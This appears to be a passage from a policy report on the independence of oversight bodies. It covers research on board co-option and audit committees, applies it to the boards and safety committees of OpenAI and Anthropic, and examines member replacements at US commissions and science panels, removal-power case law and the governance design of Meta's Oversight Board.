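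At those companies, co-option was still clearly linked to higher pay. The estimated effect was nearly four times as large as in the main analysis, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The result on dismissals only just passed a lenient statistical test, and the result on investment did not pass. So there is fair evidence that co-option causes higher pay, some evidence that it protects chief executives from dismissal after poor results, and little evidence that it causes more investment.

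### Independent by the rules and still co-opted

The exchanges' independence rules cover a director's ties to the company, such as a job there, a relative in management or a business relationship, but not who proposed the director. A person with no such ties passes the test even if the chief executive suggested her because they are old friends or think alike. She owes him her seat, and she may share his outlook, a problem that Kwak, writing about bank regulators, calls cultural capture.

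Such directors are common. In the sample of Coles and colleagues, about 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but half of those had joined after the chief executive took office. The independent share stayed almost constant through a chief executive's time in office, while the co-opted share rose steadily as he replaced earlier independent directors with new ones. Shareholders who looked only at the independent share would have missed this change.

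The co-opted independent directors behaved much like other co-opted directors. Boards with more of them paid the chief executive more and reacted less to poor returns. Pay was lower and reactions were stronger on boards with more of the independent directors who had hired the chief executive. Once the researchers accounted for co-option, the share of independent directors explained very little about dismissals or pay. This probably helps to explain why earlier research, which treated both groups as one, found such mixed effects from independent directors.

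Newcomers might be lenient out of inexperience rather than loyalty. Coles and colleagues tested this by allowing for the directors' average length of service, and the results barely changed. However, they could not observe loyalty directly. From a director's joining date, they could infer only that the chief executive had an opportunity to influence the choice.

### The measure at OpenAI and Anthropic

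Applied to the two AI companies' most recently known boards, the measure gives high figures:

| Body | Starting date used | Co-opted members | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Altman becomes chief executive, 2019 | 9 of 11 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Altman returns, November 2023 | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Either date | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
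| Anthropic's board | Dario Amodei co-founds the company, 2021 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Dario Amodei co-founds the company, 2021 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

All of these figures are well above the average of 0.47, but the measure fits neither company well. At OpenAI, the result depends on when Altman's tenure is taken to start. The first figure treats his five days out of office as an interruption, and the second treats his return as a new appointment. The two figures differ only in whether they count Bret Taylor, the chairman, who joined in the deal that brought Altman back. Counting Taylor simply as Altman's appointee would be misleading because the departing directors had some say in that deal, but Taylor did not hire Altman either.

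OpenAI's board also included a clear exception to the pattern. Helen Toner was a co-opted director, since she joined in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, but she voted to dismiss him.

Paul Christiano is another awkward case, because the measure goes by joining dates and doesn't capture members' views or experience. It rates him as co-opted as the two bankers who joined in July 2026, although his personal statement expresses doubts about the industry, including OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The two bankers may also differ from each other. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Robin Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, and a risk officer's job includes telling colleagues to stop.

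Co-option is hard to interpret at Anthropic because Amodei is a founder. Nobody on the board hired him, and every director from outside the founding group joined after he did. Co-option at such a company will be high whether the founder fills the board with friends or lets others choose the directors. At Anthropic, the trust elected three of the four co-opted directors, including both members of the safety committee, and investors elected the fourth.

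In terms of the bargaining model, the trust tries to take most board seats out of the negotiation between the directors and a successful chief executive. Outsiders can't tell from the co-option figure whether this has worked. They would need to know who first suggested Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and whether the trustees ever rejected someone Amodei wanted.

A finding by Coles and colleagues applies more easily to OpenAI. The directors who supervised most strictly in their study were independent and had joined before the chief executive, and they made up about a third of the average board. OpenAI has at most one such director, Adam D'Angelo, and his company is an OpenAI customer.

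### Audit committees and the accounts

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's financial reporting. It meets the outside auditors and the company's finance managers, and reviews the accounts, the audit and the internal controls. It also helps settle disagreements between auditors and managers, who can honestly differ about how to apply an accounting rule. It is probably the closest thing an ordinary company has to an AI company's safety committee, since both committees have to judge technical work done by people who know more about it than they do.

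American rules on audit committees became stricter in two steps. In December 1999 the stock exchanges required large listed companies to have at least three directors on the committee with no relationship that might compromise their independence, but allowed one exception per company. Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act and accompanying exchange rules, every member of the committee must be independent. Companies must also disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert.

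Klein's research covers the years before these reforms, when companies still differed enough to compare. She collected 687 sets of annual accounts for 1991 to 1993 from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. She was looking for earnings management, in which managers distort profits upwards or downwards. She started from accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. An accrual can be legitimate, as when a company records a sale before the customer pays.

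Some accruals are larger than a company's business would explain, however. Klein estimated the normal amount from the growth in a company's sales and the value of its property and equipment, using other companies in the same industry as a guide. She then subtracted:

abnormal accruals = actual accruals − expected accruals

All the figures are relative to the company's total assets. A large gap in either direction suggests manipulation, although it can also mean that the company had an unusual year.

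In the 2000 version of the study, abnormal accruals were larger when independent directors were not a majority of the audit committee. Klein found no further benefit from making every member independent, which the exchanges had just begun to require. In her simplest comparisons, the pattern disappeared when she moved the threshold from a majority to 40% or 60%. A majority threshold makes sense if the committee decides by vote, as in the median-member example, but a result this sensitive to the choice of threshold may also be partly due to chance.

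The published version, Klein's (2002) *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, gives stronger support for independence. It reports that abnormal accruals were smaller where either the audit committee or the whole board was more independent, and that they rose sharply when a company made either group less independent. The second finding is better evidence than a comparison between companies because it follows a change of membership within the same company. It still does not prove cause, since managers who intend to distort the accounts might first remove the directors most likely to object.

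Rules now require all members of American audit committees to be independent, so later researchers have had to look for other differences. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) applied the co-option measure to audit committees alone. Companies with more co-opted committees had more accounting misstatements and larger abnormal accruals. The misstatements make this finding more convincing than accruals alone would, because they are actual errors rather than departures from a statistical estimate.

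A more recent study, *Board co-option and audit quality*, used 9,605 yearly observations of listed American companies. Boards that were more co-opted were less likely to choose one of the four largest accounting firms as their auditor and paid lower audit fees. The effect was weaker at companies with better governance scores or a committee for social responsibility. Both measures of audit quality are indirect. A low fee may mean the auditors did less checking, or that the company's accounts were simple to check. But the study suggests co-option may affect how much outside scrutiny a board buys, as well as how directors use the information they already have.

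### Long service and staggered boards

Coles and colleagues found little evidence that long-serving directors are the most lenient, as would be expected if loyalty to the chief executive grew with time. They quote the governance expert Nell Minow, who said that pushing a chief executive for answers gets harder "the longer they're on a board". But in their data, the average length of directors' service made no difference to investment or to how dismissals of chief executives depended on returns, and boards with longer-serving directors paid their chief executives less.

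Long service appears to mean different things for different directors. A director who has served for 15 years under three chief executives may feel no special loyalty to the third, while another may have spent the same 15 years with the chief executive who brought her in. Average service across all directors does not distinguish between these cases. These results come from secondary checks in a study of co-option, so they are weak evidence for or against term limits, but they suggest that it matters which chief executive a director joined under.

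A staggered board, on which only some seats come up for election each year, protects directors from a hostile investor. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen argued in 2005 that this protection harms shareholders. They found that companies with staggered boards had a lower market value relative to their assets than comparable companies without them. Their explanation was that managers with little fear of removal have less reason to perform well. Coles and colleagues cite a related finding by Olubunmi Faleye that chief executives' pay depended less on performance at companies with staggered boards.

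Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe disputed in 2017 that staggered boards lower a company's value. A low value may be the reason a company adopts a staggered board, since a cheap company is an attractive takeover target. They therefore tracked companies over many years as those companies adopted or abandoned staggered boards. They found no sign that staggered boards reduced value in the long run. At companies that invested heavily in innovation, or depended on lasting relationships with groups such as employees and customers, value tended to rise. A possible reason is that people commit more readily to a long project if a new owner cannot suddenly cancel it.

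The later study handles the problem of cause and effect better but does not remove it, because companies also choose when to change their boards. Its findings on innovative companies seem more relevant to Anthropic, whose board will become staggered if the founders' special share ever lapses. But both sides of the dispute measured value to shareholders. A staggered board protects whoever is already on it, so its effect on safety would depend on whether the sitting directors cared more about safety than the people trying to replace them did.

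### From accounts and share prices to AI safety

In most of these studies, good supervision means supervision on behalf of shareholders. A board that dismisses its chief executive after poor returns counts as vigilant. At an AI company, returns may be poor because the chief executive delayed a dangerous model, and a board that is vigilant in this sense might punish the delay. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic also have a public mission to consider, so these studies don't show that a less co-opted board would be more cautious. It would probably be more willing to confront the chief executive, but it might do so because the company was moving too slowly.

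One of Klein's findings might reverse for a committee that oversees AI safety. She found that abnormal accruals were smaller when an outside shareholder with at least 5% of the company sat on the audit committee. Only about 2% of her sample had such a member, so the evidence is thin, but the logic is clear enough, because an investor with a lot of money at stake wants accurate accounts. The same investor might lose a great deal if a safety committee halted a release. Anthropic bars its trustees from owning shares for this reason, although owning shares might well make them better at overseeing the accounts.

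Audit committees also work with outside auditors, who apply detailed accounting standards developed over many decades. Safety committees mostly lack such help. Accounting errors often come to light later, when a company has to correct its accounts, so researchers can count them and compare committees. No similar count exists of dangerous models that safety committees wrongly approved, and the most serious failures might be so rare that a careless committee could look successful for years. A safety committee without independent testers probably depends more on management than an audit committee does, which would make its members' loyalty more important.

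The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over. The average company in the sample of Coles and colleagues had annual sales of $5.3 billion, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion. An average from thousands of ordinary companies is a poor guide to two very unusual ones, especially when one is part of a nonprofit's portfolio and a trust elects most of the other's directors.

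The finding most likely to apply to AI oversight bodies is that directors' formal independence poorly predicts how they behave. This finding depends on directors' relationship with the person they supervise, which changes little whether they review financial accounts or AI test results. There is therefore good reason to ask who proposed each director whom OpenAI's board counts as independent under its agreement with California.

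Even so, a co-opted committee can still request delays. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally done so. At the time of his testimony, three of the committee's four known members had joined the board after Altman's return. Without knowing which models the members let through, it is impossible to tell whether a less co-opted committee would have requested more or longer delays.

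## What happened when members of public commissions and science panels were replaced

Since 2017 Donald Trump and his officials have removed members from a federal board that oversees surveillance, the science panels of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the federal committee that recommends vaccines. These bodies kept largely the same written mandates, so they are better evidence of the effects of changing members than the AI bodies that governments closed.

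### Why legislators tie an agency's hands

Legislators who create an agency soon know less about its work than its officials do. If the agency departs from what they intended, they may struggle to correct it, because those who gain from the new policy will try to block an amendment. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators therefore use procedure to steer an agency before it makes decisions.

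An agency may have to announce its plans, hear from affected groups, collect evidence and give reasons that a court can review. The announcement gives legislators time to object before a policy takes effect. The hearings help the groups that supported the original law, because officials must consider their evidence even after the law's sponsors have retired. Rules about committee membership can have the same effect. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be balanced, so an official cannot lawfully fill one with people who all share the same viewpoint.

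Rules about how agencies make decisions tend to protect existing policy, according to *Political Origins of APA*, a study of the 1946 law that sets such rules for American agencies. An official who wants to change a policy has to spend time and gather evidence, while one who leaves it alone usually does not. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by the same three scholars, who write jointly as McNollgast, analyses these arrangements as a game in which players move in turn and each tries to anticipate the next player's move.

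Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when an agency's own officials pull it away from the law's purpose, and coalitional drift when later politicians do so after the coalition that passed the law has lost power. In a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that the usual remedies for bureaucratic drift, such as a power to dismiss members, pass to whoever wins the next election and so can make coalitional drift easier.

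Suppose the legislators who create a safety commission want a caution level of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The commissioners would choose 5 if left alone, and the opposition wants 3.

| Design | While the founders hold power | After the opposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians can dismiss commissioners | 7 | 3 |
| Commissioners have protected terms | 5 | 5 |

If those in power can dismiss commissioners, policy matches the founders' wishes exactly until they lose power, and is then four points away. If commissioners have protected terms, policy is always two points away. Allowing dismissal therefore brings policy closer to the founders' wishes on average if they expect to hold power more than half the time, and protected terms do if they expect to hold it less often. The example oversimplifies by assuming that commissioners obey anyone who can dismiss them, but it explains why sensible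 legislators might choose either design.

### A surveillance watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether the government's counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, and its members can read classified files. MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025) summarises a court filing by two members. They argued that members originally served at the president's "pleasure", but that Congress later protected the board by deleting that phrase and giving members fixed, staggered terms. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

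In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had four members, because the Senate had not acted on President Biden's nominee for the fifth seat. President Trump then removed the three Democrats. He had nominated two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

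Three months earlier, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) had set out what the board could not do without a quorum. It could not advise the government as a board on laws, regulations or executive orders, publish board reports on counterterrorism, or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. It also could not send Congress its regular half-yearly report, so the staff were to send a short note explaining why. The staff could still interview people and request documents for projects that a full board had started, but if an agency refused to cooperate, they could not take the matter to the agency's head.

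Staff could also publish a report under their own name if a board with a quorum had started the project, the report stated that no quorum had approved it, and all remaining members agreed to publish it. Williams was the only member left, so she could stop any staff report by herself. If she had left too, staff could not have published any.

On 2 April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a report on it. Section 702 lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and the agencies sometimes collect Americans' messages along with them. In a 2023 report, the board's three Democrats had recommended that officials get a court's approval before reading those messages. Tucker of the Associated Press described the board as sharply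 divided, and Beth Williams was in the minority. By 2026 she was the only member. The board now praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' messages too rarely, which "could lead to a failure to identify threats" (quoted in Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

This is unusually direct evidence of membership drift, because the subject and the formal mandate stayed the same and the two sides' positions in 2023 are on record. Removing the three members of the majority left a member of the minority to approve the next report. But Congress had also tightened the rules in 2024, and the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. A full board might also have found less to criticise, although its Democrats would probably have written a dissent if the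 board had asked for more searches.

Critics did not accept the report as the board's work. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The board replied that its staff were still producing professional reports under rules that a full board had adopted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, described the report as comprehensive and as making a strong case for renewing the programme.

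Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers* quotes a further defence from Williams, who reminded an audience that two Democrats had once been the only members and that the board's work had not become meaningless then either. According to Lawfare, the board had lost its quorum twice before, for 20 months from January 2017 and again from the summer of 2021 until February 2022. Because the board needs three of its five members to act, three vacancies can stop it even when no president removes anyone. In 2025, however, a president created the vacancies deliberately and chose which side would remain.

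### Science panels without grant holders

On 31 October 2017, Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA early in Trump's first term, barred scientists with current EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He used a general rule rather than picking out individuals, and scientists had to choose between the grant and the seat. Gilmer (2019) reported for E&E News that the rule covered 22 panels on environmental and public health questions. The law firm Jackson Kelly's *Courts Reject Challenges to Directive Prohibiting EPA Grant Recipients from Participation* explains that at least one of two doctors who later took part in a lawsuit had lost a seat on the Science Advisory Board or was about to unless they gave up their grants. Congress's auditors found in 2019 that university scientists made up a smaller share of some of the panels than when Trump took office.

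Pruitt defended the rule as a way to keep advisers independent of the EPA. A scientist whose laboratory relies on EPA money may hesitate to contradict the agency, much as a company's paid adviser may hesitate to contradict the company. He and others also believed the panels leaned towards regulation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*.

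The worry about dependence was reasonable, but Pruitt acted on it selectively. He exempted people whose grants went through state, tribal or local governments, as Midpage's *Physicians for Social Responsibility* notes, although they depended on EPA money too. Gottlieb (2020), who works for the group that brought the lawsuit, writes in *Big win in court!* that Pruitt also set no comparable limit on members from industry. A company's employee has at least as much reason to want weak pollution rules as a grant holder has to want strict ones.

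The rule also reduced the expertise available to the EPA's advisory committees. Competition for EPA grants is fierce, so the winners are often leaders in their fields, and the agency directs its money towards newly recognised problems. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises briefs that made this argument. Nearly all of the few people who understand a new pollutant well may have received EPA funding.

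The challengers lost at first. In February 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the doctors' case, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019). A month later, another court dismissed an environmental group's case because the group had not shown that the rule had harmed any of its members. But in April 2020, a federal court in New York cancelled the rule, and days later a unanimous appeals court in Washington overturned McFadden's decision. The appeals judges held that the EPA had not reasonably explained its change of policy, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

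The EPA did not appeal against the New York judgment and went back to its earlier policy, although it still claimed the authority to change that policy if it gave good reasons. The outcome fits the argument of McCubbins and his colleagues, because an old requirement to give reasons had defeated a new official's plan. But defeating the plan took two and a half years, and the court did not make the EPA reopen the membership of any panel. A scientist who had lost a seat in 2017 could apply again but had no right to get it back.

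### Seventeen vaccine advisers

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Their advice had unusual force for an advisory body because the CDC's schedules determine which vaccines insurers must cover without charge and which several public programmes pay for (Medical Economics, 2026).

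Kennedy justified the dismissals in the *Wall Street Journal* by saying that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. He also objected that Biden had appointed all the members, so without dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause this delay, but Kennedy could also appeal to the common argument that a newly elected government should be able to choose its advisers.

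Kennedy's charge about conflicts of interest was weaker. Members with a conflict had to declare it and abstain from the votes it affected, and conflicts had become much less common since 2000. If conflicts were the problem, he could have removed only the members who had them.

The new committee soon gave different advice:

| Subject | Earlier recommendation | Change | After the March 2026 ruling |
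|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth | All newborns | New members voted to weaken it | Vote suspended |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Most people | Kennedy withdrew part of it, then new members voted to weaken it further | New members' votes suspended |
| Routine childhood vaccines | A longer list | CDC shortened it on 5 January 2026 | Cut suspended |

The hepatitis B vote is the best evidence that replacing the members changed the committee's decisions. The vaccine had been recommended for every newborn for decades, and the new committee voted to change this within months of its appointment, as Say Ahhh! Health Policy Blog's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) describes. The committee had the same mandate as its predecessor. The evidence on COVID-19 vaccines is less clear, because Kennedy had withdrawn some of the recommendations before he dismissed any members.

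Kennedy shortened the childhood schedule by changing the advice on six vaccines without consulting the committee, according to *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, an account by Arizona's public health association. An official who can replace a whole committee may also be willing to bypass it. In that case, the official is directly responsible for much of what looks like the effect of new members.

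The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 6 January 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled that they had the right to bring the case, according to the American Public Health Association's *Court Rejects HHS's Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit* (2026). AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) reports that on 16 March he suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 new members and all the votes the new committee had taken.

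Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the requirement for a balanced committee and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a body of vaccine experts, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). He did not rule on whether the new vaccine advice was medically sound. His order removed the new members' influence but did not reinstate the old ones, so the committee lost its quorum.

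The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members, so the votes they had already cast would remain suspended even if it won. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, Zorn said Kennedy could not get the committee working again because the court might block any replacements as well. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and that it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to address.

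The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Supporters of the order could say that this protected patients from bad advice, and Andrew Pincus, the medical groups' lawyer, called it "important protection". But it also left nobody to recommend the coming season's flu shots or advise on new vaccines, and it is much harder for courts to rebuild a good committee than to stop one from doing the wrong thing.

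### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The EPA and vaccine cases depended on how officials had chosen new members. Other cases concern whether a president may dismiss existing members. Since 1935, the rule for many commissions had come from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Courts later relied on that decision to uphold similar protections at other multi-member bodies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

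In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, and Slaughter sued. She won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that commissioners exercise power that belongs to the president, so the president must be able to remove them. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes him as writing that only then can they "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the ...".

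That is also the best argument for the decision. If no elected official can dismiss the leaders of an agency that can fine companies, voters have little influence over how it uses its power. Zack Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the ruling applies to any president, so future Democratic presidents will gain as much from it as Trump. Voters can now more easily correct, through the president, every commission whose members could previously be removed only for cause. The drawback, which Horn and Shepsle described, is that a president can also more easily bend those commissions to other purposes.

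The decision has limits. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates necessarily carries executive power, and gave courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the justices ruled on Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for cause. They found that the government had not given her a proper chance to answer the charges. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the Cook ruling as narrow.

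The privacy board is a harder case because it advises and reports but cannot punish anyone or make binding rules. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, finding that overseeing counterterrorism work was incompatible with dismissal at will, according to the National Law Review. An appeals court suspended their reinstatement that July, and the case then waited for a decision in *Slaughter*. It was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the result could affect other agencies.

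LeBlanc and Felten can argue that their board holds none of the executive power that concerned Roberts. But they also have to show that Congress protected them from removal, since the board's law doesn't include the words "for cause." Under an 1897 precedent, a fixed term limits how long someone may serve but doesn't guarantee that they will serve that long, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*.

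If Congress created a commission that could license or ban AI models, the president could now almost certainly remove its members at will. Congress might still be able to protect the members of an expert panel that only published findings, depending partly on how the courts decide the privacy board's case. *Slaughter* does not affect private bodies, so Anthropic could give its trustees protection from removal that Congress can no longer give an FTC commissioner.

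### Do party-balance rules help?

Congress has also tried to keep commissions stable by limiting how many members may belong to one party, such as three of the five at the FTC. Sceptics long suspected that presidents evaded these limits by appointing members of the other party who secretly agreed with them.

Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested this suspicion in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018). They used appointees' political donations to estimate their views, and found that members appointed from the opposite party did differ from the president's own party. The difference had grown in recent decades as the parties moved apart, leaving fewer conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans to appoint. Donations are only a rough guide to how someone will vote on a technical question, but the study gives good reason to think party balance is more than a formality.

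Two minority members on a board of five cannot outvote the majority, but they can still ask awkward questions, publish a dissent and warn Congress, as Williams could in 2023. However, party-balance rules limit whom a president may appoint and seldom require him to appoint anyone. When Trump removed the Democrats from the FTC and the privacy board, neither body broke its limit on members from one party, because empty seats do not count toward that limit. Blacksberg (2026) reports in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* that Trump went further in the summer of 2026 and removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections.

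Feinstein and Hemel's evidence comes from a period when most commissioners served out their terms, so their finding may not fully hold after *Slaughter*. When the president can dismiss members of the opposing party at any time, they have less reason to dissent, and the president has less reason to tolerate dissent.

### When regulators and industry exchange staff

Pruitt and Kennedy both said they were removing panel members who had a stake in the outcome. The same concern arises when regulators take jobs in the industry they regulated, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he moved from Anthropic's trust to its management. Such moves can be a reward for leniency, but they can also happen because regulators have knowledge that companies need.

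In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They tried to determine whether banks hired regulators for their expertise or as a reward for going easy on them. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, we would expect more moves when enforcement was lax. Instead, they found more moves in both directions when enforcement was strict. Expertise explains this pattern better, because strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable to banks.

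*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found a similar but more mixed result among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The prospect of a private job was generally associated with tougher enforcement. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning cases against them. But the study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

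In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. A company might hire the examiners who understood its inventions best, which could explain why they granted more of its good applications, but that would not explain the lower quality.

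The difference may depend on what future employers can see. A lawyer who wins in court shows skill to every law firm in the city, while an examiner's leniency is most obvious to the company that benefits. Work on an AI safety committee seems closer to the examiner's, because the company knows how each member behaved and other employers mostly do not. Publishing members' votes and reasons would make a reputation for rigour more useful, even to members who hope to work in the industry later.

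## Which rules keep an oversight body steady, and what they cost

Membership rules can make overseers slower to replace, harder to punish and more difficult to abolish. They also make mistakes harder to correct. Nine kinds of rule matter most:

| Rule | What it makes harder | Case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members or outsiders fill vacancies | A company choosing ever friendlier overseers | A DeepMind manager had the final say on new health reviewers | Members may keep choosing people like themselves |
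| Long, staggered terms | One appointer replacing everyone quickly | The UN panel's 40 terms all end in 2029 | Members' knowledge goes out of date |
| Removal only for stated reasons | Punishing members for their decisions | The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its whole AI board in a day | Poor members stay |
| Deadlines for filling seats | Weakening a body by leaving seats empty | The US privacy board lost its quorum | Hurried choices |
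| Required expertise | Replacing experts with loyal amateurs | A judge suspended 13 of Kennedy's vaccine advisers | Fewer candidates, many with industry ties |
| Limits on shares and later jobs | Rewarding lenient members | Cuéllar went from Anthropic's trust to its management | Good candidates decline |
| Secure funding | Starving a body of money | Meta's trust has money only until 2028 | A bad body keeps its money too |
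| Right to publish | Burying criticism | DeepMind's health reviewers published critical reports | Staff may share less |
| Large majority to amend or dissolve | Abolishing a body that objects | Google closed its council after nine days | Flaws are harder to repair |

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They think no single design suits every company. One of their main examples is Meta's Oversight Board, which decides cases about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its written rules cover almost everything in the table, so it shows what such rules can do for a body that depends on one company's money.

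### How Meta separated the board from itself

In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) consulted outsiders on a draft charter for the board. Most supported placing an independent trust between the company and the board, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) explains that some worried the company would be able to remove members, so Facebook gave that power to the trust.

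Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust. The trust owns a small company that contracts with the board's members and employs their staff. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) describes the trust's work as mostly administrative, such as payroll, the annual budget and the formal appointment of members. Trustees have no say in cases. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law, but it can reject broader recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 such recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. That share is high, but some of the recommendations may have required little change from Meta.

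The board's first 20 members started in May 2020, and the plan was for about 40, according to Lawfare. Schuett and colleagues counted 22 in 2023. The bylaws let the board's size vary with its workload, so it broke no rule by staying that small.

### Who chooses the members, and who chooses the trustees

Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments to a board especially important. A company's directors can make them, or the company can set up a special committee. Schuett and colleagues often prefer a committee, because choosing members takes time and expertise.

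Meta and the first co-chairs recruited the original members. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members now interviews candidates and the whole board votes on them. The trustees then have 30 days to appoint or reject each candidate, and Meta has no vote.

Meta's influence over the trustees is much greater, and it has grown. Under the original agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), almost all trustees were to serve five-year terms, and the company could tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason only during a six-month period when a term was ending. Under the current agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), the first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can dismiss a trustee without giving a reason in the last six months of any term and also early in a renewed term. An amendment of December 2025 apparently extended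 that early period from six months to twelve.

Under the 2019 rules, a long-serving trustee could be dismissed without cause during 6 months in every 60, or a tenth of the time. The current rules extend that period to 18 months in every 36, or half the time. Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if someone files a formal complaint of serious misconduct with the police, even if no charge follows.

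Meta does not seem to have used these powers much. The six trustees the Oversight Board (2023) named in August 2023 were still serving in June 2025. But trustees receive at least $200,000 a year and approve new members and the budget, so a trustee who wants to stay has some reason to avoid candidates Meta would dislike. The Oversight Board is therefore better protected against sudden interference with its members than against a slow change in the trustees who approve them.

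### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Suppose an oversight body has nine seats, and a new president or chief executive gains the right to fill every vacancy. If members serve three-year terms and three terms end each year, the new appointer will have filled six seats, a majority, after two years. If members serve nine-year terms and one term ends each year, filling a majority takes five years.

Early resignations weaken this protection. The next table shows how long the appointer needs if some members leave soon after the change of power, assuming that their terms had years left and that the appointer fills their seats immediately.

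| Early resignations | Three-year terms, three ending each year | Nine-year terms, one ending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 1 year |

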